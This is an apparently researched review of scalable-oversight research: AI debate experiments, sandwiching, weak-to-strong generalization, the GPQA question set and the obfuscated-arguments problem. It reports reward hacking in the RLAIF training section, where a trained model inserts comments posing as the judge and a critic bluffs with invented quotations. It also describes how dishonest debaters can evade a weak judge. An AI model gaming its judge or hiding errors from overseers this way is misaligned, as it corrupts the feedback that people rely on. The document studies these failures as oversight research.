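|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who had never seen the story did almost as well as annotators with access to the text, who had scored 89% on the hard questions in QuALITY. (Khan and colleagues expected readers to do somewhat better on their own selection of questions, which left out ambiguous ones.) The gap was larger for the model judge, which scored 92.5% when it could read the story. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

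Debaters could produce gains like these by bringing the judge evidence she lacks or by exposing each other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues found that two consultants' speeches, read side by side, helped the judge almost as much as a debate, which suggests that the evidence matters more. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 62.0% after reading the two consultants. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% and 82.2%. Rebuttal may therefore help a little when the question is hard.

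Khan and colleagues also tried a few tasks with nothing hidden from the judge and found that debate gave no gain over asking the judge directly. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Khan and colleagues reported these results only for cases where the judge was the same model as the debaters. With no hidden text and no capability gap, the debaters had little to offer that the judge couldn't have worked out alone, so the result is weaker evidence against debate than it first appears.

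### Nine tasks, three with a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, made the missing comparison by testing judges weaker than the debaters on tasks with and without hidden text. On three tasks, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read an article. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They took 128 questions from each task and reduced every question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

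Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers acknowledged that consultancy is a weak baseline. Suppose a judge would be right 80% of the time on her own. If she always believes a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, her accuracy falls to 50%. A debate that left her at 75% would beat consultancy by 25 points, but she would still do better without help.

So the more informative comparison is with a judge who answers alone. Debate clearly beat that only on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, and even there it did no better than giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters.

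Another part of the study, in which a consultant could choose which answer to defend, was more encouraging. The judge was equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong choices. When an opponent then argued for the other answer, the judge became slightly less likely to accept a right choice and much less likely to accept a wrong one. This difference matters to developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts, because the model will learn to repeat confident errors that the judge accepts.

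Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons not to give up on debate without hidden text. Developers had mostly trained the judge models to answer questions, so judging a debate was unfamiliar to the models. The researchers also hadn't trained the debaters. Experiments in 2026 used stronger judges, and some also used trained debaters.

### Critics who can classify better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) withheld no information from the judge and trained no models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a second copy acting as critic said whether it agreed, and both argued their positions. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most earlier studies, the critic was free to agree with the proposer.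 In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to defend an answer it judged to be false.

The researchers scored judges by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct solutions and one for recognizing incorrect ones. Each F1 score is high only if the judge finds most solutions of that kind and rarely mistakes the other kind for it. A judge who approves everything therefore gets a poor average, even if most solutions are correct.

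They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
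| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. With the critic's help, the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's. This improvement over the judge's unaided score is a better result than most of the 2024 tasks without hidden text produced. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

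The explanation is uncertain because there were only five pairs. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking disappeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would have been enough alone. In their post *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead described the pattern as a threshold of ability that the judge has to exceed. The programming results fit this description too. The judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems alone, and the two that didn't benefit could solve 59% and 52%.

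Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The successful method is therefore closer to asking for a second opinion than to the long exchanges Irving and colleagues imagined.

### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues) reported the results of training the debaters. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts supply the reward for training another model. The risk is reward hacking, where the model being trained gains reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

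The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. In the baseline, the trained model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, so six votes out of eight earn 0.75. In debate, the same model also plays Bob, who criticises Alice's solution before the judge votes. Bob's reward is 1 − r, here 0.25. The judge sees the problem, Alice's written solution and Bob's critique, but not the private reasoning that either player does first. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

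At the start of training, Alice solved slightly fewer of the test problems than the judge, which could solve about 67% by itself. Alice overtook the judge during training.

To see whether the judge was still reliable, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of incorrect ones it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Accuracy would be misleading here because once 90% of the solutions are correct, a judge can be right about 90% of the time by accepting nearly everything.

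In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. Alice learned to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's accuracy reached 72.6% and then declined. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level.

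Alice reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that score, although the gain at the peak was only two percentage points. The lasting accuracy is probably more valuable than that gain, because developers can't see when accuracy begins to fall on a task without known answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. The evidence comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the researchers warned that their statistical method overstates confidence in the comparison at the peak.

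Debate did this only when the researchers kept the critiques short. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but also made it harder for Bob to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think debate training will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge unless developers restrain the players.

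Kenton and colleagues (2026) discuss a concurrent experiment by another group that supports this concern. That group also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the other group to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

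When Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, Bob began to bluff and often invented quotations from Alice's solution. The judge was easily swayed even though it had the solution in front of it. In the QuALITY debates, hiding the story made the judge's task harder, but the experimenters also gave her software that would have caught invented quotations, a protection this weaker judge lacked.

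With the weaker judge, letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy almost to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals useless, but they measured single verdicts and did no training.

Another test showed that a knowledgeable critic can still fail to help. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he made much slower progress when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too noisy for him to learn from.

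### People and weaker models as judges

Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues (2026) used human judges. Carro and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October, tested both people and models as judges, again without hiding any text from them. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

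People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), while in the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so part of the rise could come from people losing confidence in a mistaken belief. The percentages correspond to a group of 92 people, too few for an ordinary test to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Another group, which read debates before discussing them together, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118). Together, the results from the two groups make it fairly likely that debate helped.

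Debate had mixed effects on model judges that were given no instructions about what to believe beforehand. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to help them. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had plenty of room to improve but fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

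Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found a similar problem with weak judges on expert-level questions in science and other subjects. They selected 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one was right, and had GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B judge between them. The judges were right 19.6% of the time when they answered alone from the full list of options, and 49.2% of the time after a debate.

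A judge who tossed a coin between the two models' answers would have been right half the time, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Judges who read the two models' arguments, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0% of the time. When the models could change their answers and try to reach agreement, judges were right 62.1% of the time, mostly by accepting whatever the models agreed on. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have given about 65%.

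The questions were unusually difficult because the researchers kept only those on which two strong models disagreed. The cooperative method also assumes that the models are honestly looking for the answer, while debate is supposed to work even when one of them isn't. Still, debate did no better than chance on average, even though the conditions were close to those it was designed for. The debaters were far more capable than the judges, and no information was hidden from the judges.

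### Did capability gaps replace hidden text?

In the 2022 to 2024 studies of language-model debaters, debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (2026) later found gains without hidden text, so hidden information isn't necessary for a positive result, as defined here. This timing is consistent with the explanation that researchers may have needed hidden text to get clear results from the earlier models, and that real capability gaps and training later partly replaced it.

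Researchers did not need to deny judges information to start experimenting again, since the 2022 studies let judges see the story. Hiding the story probably mattered more for the research that followed. Other researchers had little reason to continue after null results, but a jump from 60% to 88% in human judges' accuracy gave them something to explain and extend.

The evidence is weaker for the second half of this account, that capability gaps and training replaced hidden text. Arnesen and colleagues had already used training and hidden text together in 2024, so training didn't arrive as a substitute. Elasky and colleagues got their gains without training. The results from Jiang and colleagues show that a capability gap isn't enough by itself. Debate seems to need a judge who knows less than the debaters but can still check their claims, and a very weak judge may not be able to.

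The later experiments also measured different things. In 2024 the judge usually chose between two answers the experimenters had assigned. Elasky and colleagues asked the judge to assess one solution with a critic who could agree, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether a model would keep solving problems correctly during training. None of these studies repeated the nine tasks from 2024 with the newer models, so better models, easier formats and different measures could each explain part of the improvement.

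The human evidence supports the account least. Carro and colleagues hid no document, but their judges still lacked facts that Claude knew, such as past American policy on supersonic aircraft. Their result shows that debate can help people when the missing information is ordinary knowledge and the debaters have no verified quotations to offer. It provides little evidence about a true capability gap, where the judge has all the facts but can't see what follows from them.

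Supervisors can also lack information outside experiments. Kenton and colleagues (2026) list summaries of long documents and records of a coding agent's work among the tasks that need better oversight. A supervisor could in principle read all of that material, but the AI system is supposed to save her from doing so. This puts her in much the same position as the judge who hasn't read the story, and verified quotations could help her for the same reason.

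## How were the proposals turned into measurable tasks?

The 2018 proposals were meant for AI systems whose work nobody can check, so they are hard to test. If people could tell whether the supervision had succeeded, they wouldn't need a new way of supervising. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, lists this among the fundamental difficulties of scalable oversight. Researchers worked around the difficulty by picking tasks on which the supervisors were weaker than a present-day model, but for which someone else had the right answers and could grade the results.

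### A model between novices and experts

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a general method for such tests in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was health advice. GPT-3's training data contained far more text about illness than the people who answer medical questions on Reddit have read, but the model tended to continue a question the way a random internet user would. Cotra suspected that it could give better advice, but developers had no obvious way to get it to do so, because good health advice can't be scored automatically. She was less interested in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero already played better than any human, because the result of the game supplies the training signal.

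Her recipe, sandwiching, needs a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get the model to do the task as well as the more capable group would. In the health example, people with no medical training would prompt or train the model until they trusted its advice, and doctors would then assess that advice. The doctors aren't allowed to help until then. If they were, developers could just train the model on doctors' answers, which would work only as long as doctors knew more than the model.

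Sandwiching doesn't favour any one oversight method, so researchers could use it to test debate, amplification or plain conversation with a model. Some of the people Cotra consulted wanted the research to concentrate on a particular long-term plan, such as Christiano's. She thought this would probably be unhelpful as a frame for the whole effort, and doubted that anyone would find a better frame until the theory was more stable.

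Cotra also explained why nobody had done this earlier. Until about 2019, she wrote, hardly any models could beat people at tasks without a clear score, and researchers had mostly formed their alignment agendas before then. She added that models might still be too weak to take part in useful debates. Like OpenAI's 2018 statement, her account is evidence from the time that researchers were waiting for capable models.

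### Ten people and a chat assistant

At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, experts assess the result, and the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They aim for a method that eventually works on the first attempt without the experts, because no one will be able to fill the experts' role once a model is better than all of them.

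Their own experiment simplified this in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, and gave participants five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested creating a less capable group in this way, by giving people too little time or withholding facts from them.

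Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then another 100 without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
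| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants and the model together scored higher than either alone, by about ten points or more. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, some asked it about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

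The figures exclude one participant from each task, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues left them out because the design requires participants who know less than the model, but acknowledged that doing so made it harder to detect cases where the model's help is useless. Even then, the exam task barely met this requirement, because the four remaining participants' pooled unaided answers scored 66.0%, about the same as the model's best result.

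Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. A supervisor of a superhuman system would get no such feedback. Even when the pooled answer carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories, so a supervisor who relied on such answers would be wrong far more often than she expected.

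Bowman and colleagues chose conversation as an obvious starting point for the experiment and did not test any of the 2018 proposals, though they said they were eager to see trials of debate and recursive reward modelling. They thought debate was especially suited to sandwiching because it makes even a well-behaved model argue for a false answer, which gives the non-experts realistic misleading arguments to resist.

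### Replacing the people with smaller models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed people from the test altogether. They worked at OpenAI, and saw a gap between earlier theory and toy problems, among which they counted the three 2018 papers, and experiments in which people supervised models weaker than themselves. Their substitute for a human supervising a superhuman model was a small model supervising a large one. The procedure has three steps:

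1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak baseline.
2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between baseline and ceiling that the large model covers in step 2:

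PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is one half. The PGR is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

Burns and colleagues hoped the large model would outperform its supervisor rather than copy the supervisor's mistakes, because it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably already has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for. The labels only need to indicate which part of what it already knows the supervisor wants it to use.

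They tried this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, which made it less likely to follow labels that contradicted them. No method worked consistently across all the tasks, and the results were worst for predicting preferences, the task closest to how companies train chat assistants.

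Debate and amplification are meant to help the supervisor judge better. Weak-to-strong generalization, as Burns and colleagues called the effect, leaves the supervisor weak and relies on the stronger model to go beyond the supervision. The researchers pointed out that the same set-up could be used to compare both kinds of method. The set-up needs no human participants, works on any task with known answers and doesn't require the most expensive models.

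They also gave two reasons why it might be too easy. First, a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas a large model today may not be able to easily imitate a small model's mistakes. Second, today's large models were trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the tasks well. A superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work, so its knowledge might be harder to draw out.

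### What a score of 45% means

Kenton and colleagues (2026) used the same measure for debate, in their experiment on training a model against a weaker judge. The baseline was the best accuracy the model reached when it faced the judge without a critic, and the ceiling was the best accuracy it reached when they rewarded it for correct answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

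The gap was under five percentage points wide, so a gain of about two points was enough to produce this score. The researchers described the effect as small. A ratio with such a small denominator is also sensitive to noise. Replacing debate's peak accuracy with the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.7369, and keeping the other two numbers the same halves the result to 23%.

This 45% is not comparable with the 80% that Burns and colleagues reported, because the baselines differ. Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's accuracy as the baseline. In the debate experiment, the supervisor was the judge, which solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. With that as the baseline, debate recovers 76% of the gap and training without a critic recovers 56%. These scores are higher only because the baseline changed; the experiment and the two-point difference are the same.

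The formula can also hide a benefit. Both accuracies in the calculation are peaks, but debate's main advantage was that its accuracy lasted, so a comparison late in training would have favoured debate more.

### Questions that a search engine can't answer

Some researchers needed harder questions more than a better formula. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of NYU and Anthropic explained why his group was outgrowing QuALITY. In a long enough debate, the debaters would quote the whole story, and the judge could read it and ignore their arguments. The stories were also available online, so the experimenters had to keep judges off the internet. Bowman wanted questions that judges would still need the debaters' help to answer, even with every ordinary resource available.

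David Rein, who had worked on the human debate study, led the creation of a new question set at NYU called GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). People with doctoral-level training wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The group checked that another specialist in the same area could answer the questions, and that specialists in other sciences did poorly even after half an hour or more of searching the web and skimming papers.

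One question describes a chemical reaction that produces a bright yellow compound and asks how many distinct forms the final product has. A chemist might recognize the compound from its colour, but someone searching the literature may find papers about it that never mention the colour. A physicist judging a debate on this question would lack only the debaters' training in chemistry. This is closer to the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind than a debate whose judge hasn't read the story being discussed, though much of what the physicist lacks is still knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

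GPT-4 with web search answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it was too weak to serve as a debater. Bowman hoped that models would soon become good enough, though he also described this as something not to hope for.

### Why the tasks wear out

In 2023, models knew too little to debate the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues cited GPQA when they listed graduate-level science among the things that both commercial and open models do successfully. A test of oversight is only useful while the model is better than its judge and still makes mistakes. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, a judge can do well by accepting whatever they say, and an oversight method can improve the results very little.

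When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks for their study, they found that most available benchmarks had either been mastered by models already or had too many errors in their answer keys. They chose the hardest problems they could find with answers that software could check. These were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The debaters solved a little over 60% of the puzzles alone and the two judges solved 12.5% and 28.8%, so a critic could potentially help the judges improve.

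Kenton and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using a private set of competition-style mathematics questions, but other groups can't use that set to check the result. The other group that trained debaters on mathematics used an easier public set and limited its model's private reasoning. That limit makes the model a less convincing stand-in for a superhuman one.

When the judge is a model, researchers can always pick a smaller or older one to get a weaker judge, but they can't do this with human judges. Kenton and colleagues argue that using a weaker model as the judge may even be realistic, since developers might well use each generation of models to supervise the next. Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, and they are even harder to replace. Once a model is better than every expert at a task without checkable answers, no one can fill that role.

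Cotra had foreseen the concern that a technique might fail once models surpassed human experts. She thought that if it had worked for people of several ability levels and in several fields, there was no particular reason for it to fail when the model went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. That is reasonable for a small improvement, but it gives little reason to expect the technique to keep working after a large one.

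In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied larger gaps in ability between overseers and the systems they oversee. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, they used four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent to derive scaling laws, which are formulas for how results change with the ability of the systems involved. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. The researchers measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. For a given gap, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success. But in all four games that chance fell as the opponent became stronger, so a method that passes a sandwiching test can't be assumed to work when the gap is much larger.

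### Did the measures come before the experiments?

Researchers were scoring these proposals before any of the named measures existed. The pixel experiment, OpenAI's human debates and Ought's work on film reviews all measured how often judges were right. They did not depend on the idea of sandwiching, although all three used questions whose answers the experimenters knew and the judges did not.

The later measures can't have started the revival of debate. Parrish and colleagues had tested debate on timed reading questions before Bowman and colleagues published their sandwiching experiment, which used a similar time limit and cited the earlier work. The NYU study of human and GPT-4 debaters came out a few weeks before Burns and colleagues defined the "performance gap recovered" metric. GPQA grew out of the debate research because the researchers had found the limits of their earlier task. Sandwiching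 is the only measure that came early enough to have prompted the 2022 experiments. It may have encouraged them, but Ought and OpenAI had already run similar experiments without it.

A measurable task can expand a line of research by attracting people who had no part in the original idea. Cotra had expected this. She wrote that conceptual work on alignment is foggy and requires a taste that is hard to define, while a good software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and contribute to experiments on existing models.

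Weak-to-strong generalization is the clearest example. Its procedure has only three steps, and OpenAI published the code. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same steps, uses the same formula, and mentions other groups that had adopted the steps. Theorists also studied the method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns that a student trained for too long on weak labels starts to fit their errors.

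Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat weak-to-strong generalization as a statistical problem. In their model, a language model contains a mixture of concepts, and alignment only changes how much weight each one gets. The researcher never sees correct answers for the new task, only a weak model's biased ones. They prove that training the strong model on those answers leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The same is true of a popular alternative, in which the strong model sees the weak model's answers as examples and writes better ones. The strong model can infer from the examples which concept is probably wanted, but it usually leaves some weight on the wrong ones. They describe a third procedure that reaches the right answer, but say it may not be practical.

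These researchers, from the University of Michigan and other institutions, were working on a question that OpenAI had posed in a form statisticians recognize. It's harder to say how much the score itself attracted them, since OpenAI's reputation and the low cost of the experiments could also have drawn them in. Their work isn't a revival of a 2018 proposal, because weak-to-strong generalization was a new idea in 2023.

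Some of these papers also had a different purpose. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, wanted to make training cheaper. They trained a small model on problems with checkable answers, measured how its behaviour changed, and used that change as a reward for larger models. One larger model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, although its small teacher scored only 51.3%. This is a useful engineering result, but it did not involve a supervisor who lacked the right answers. Counting papers with "weak-to-strong" in the title would therefore overstate how much research on oversight the measure produced.

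### What a score leaves out

A commenter on Cotra's post objected that research of this kind tends to produce whatever people can measure. If developers judge success by human feedback, they will get systems whose work looks good to humans, and those systems will also make the most impressive demonstrations. The commenter made an exception for sandwiching because the experts stay out of the training, but gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in general without a major conceptual advance. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business already face a version of the problem when they draft a contract. The commenter expected an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two could together.

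Cotra agreed that looking good without being good was a serious danger, and that the experts had to stay out. But she thought that attempts at sandwiching could lead to the conceptual advance, and that a real success would impress machine-learning researchers more than ordinary human feedback does. The commenter replied that an impressive result is much easier to produce than a solution, so most impressive results would avoid the hard part. They disagreed mainly about how hard the problem is. Cotra thought people had tried too little so far for anyone to know.

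Later experiments give the objection some support. Kenton and colleagues (2026) scored only the final answer to each mathematics problem, because software can check it. In theory, debate makes judging easier by leading the judge to a single flawed step. But a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who has found the flaw may have to solve the whole problem to decide whether the answer is correct. This removes some of the advantage debate was supposed to give. The researchers also warn that plausible but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect on questions of value, or where no answer is clearly correct.

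Burns and colleagues partly addressed this kind of criticism. They said their set-up removed a major weakness of earlier experiments but did not perfectly copy the future problem, and they expected researchers to keep improving it. Because they checked results against the correct answers many times during development, they risked tuning their methods to the score. To guard against this, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until late in the project.

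Another commenter objected that sandwiching assumes the experts are right, a problem that better tests of the same kind won't solve. Doctors can grade medical advice because people largely agree on what good medical advice is. On a question such as abortion, experts and non-experts may disagree without either being mistaken, and a non-expert who trained a model to reproduce the experts' opinions would be training it against her own.

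## Did new theory and the limits of human feedback also matter?

In 2020, people standing in for the AI systems at OpenAI found a fault in the rules of debate that better models and better tasks can't repair. Theorists have since worked on it, and their new theorems count as part of the revival as defined here, although they involve no experiments. Demand may also have changed, because AI companies began training their products on human judgments and the limits of the people judging became a practical problem.

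### An error that neither side can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard parts. Both debaters know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

Suppose the question is whether 91 is a prime number. A quick test shows that it isn't: if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. The test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice nevertheless says that 91 is prime and supports this with two claims:

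- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

If 91 had factors, one of them would be below 10, so the two claims together would prove her right. Bob knows from the test that at least one claim is false, and he can find out which by trying eight numbers. With a number of several hundred digits, a test like this is still quick, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, so Bob has to guess which claim to challenge. Alice splits that claim into two smaller ranges, and he guesses again. He will almost certainly end up at a range with no factor, where the judge finds that Alice is right.

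Barnes and Christiano gave a similar example but doubted that it would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure. They worried more about the physics puzzles in their human debates, where the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. A dishonest debater could pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then defend that claim in the same way. In a version using formal logic, each split leaves exactly one false claim, and neither debater knows which, so after ten splits only one of 1,024 claims is false.

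The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments about the physics puzzles each had about 30 steps, even with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater says it contains an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

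Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw if its conclusion were false. That requires the argument to be limited in size, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. They had no solution, and they thought the problem also limited iterated amplification.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that first circulated in 2023, offered a partial repair. It dropped the 2018 assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If an AI system needs T steps to solve a problem when it doesn't have to convince anyone, the honest debater in the paper's protocol needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments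 doesn't grow with T.

The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out all of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using only the earlier steps it depends on.

This stops the trick with prime numbers, because Alice can no longer claim that a range contains no factors without showing every division. She would never finish doing that for a number with several hundred digits.

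Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) used legal contracts as an example. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but developers can't afford to have an expert read every contract that a model drafts during training. Under this protocol, the expert would read only the disputed passage.

They also allowed for disagreement among people. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice might estimate that three quarters of human raters would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the developers ask raters, and Alice wins if the real share is close enough to her estimate. Small errors in these estimates must not change the overall conclusion too much. The average answer in a survey meets this condition, but whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one wrong answer would change the result.

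The number of human judgments can be large even if it doesn't grow. The published protocol for varying human judgments requires 192d² log 100 judgments to settle one dispute, where d is 150 times a measure of the conclusion's sensitivity to errors. If that measure is 1, the total is about 20 million. The constants were probably chosen to make the proof convenient, so this isn't an estimate of the number needed in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

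Computer scientists already knew ways for a single untrusted system to convince a much weaker checker. The main theorems behind those methods fail when the computation has to consult a black box, such as a person whose judgment nobody can write out as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by adding a second system to argue against the first.

The protocol's main limitation is that Alice must be able to write her entire argument in a form that people could check. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post had similarly suggested that both debaters write out full arguments and quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this restriction is serious. A calculation that is short for an AI system can become far too long once every step is simple enough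 for a person. The debaters then have to go back to splitting the problem into parts and following only a few of them, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Letting the honest side be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the splitting but no longer required Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each part a probability. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She gains points if she is right about the direction of his error and loses points if she is wrong. Human judgment settles the last round.

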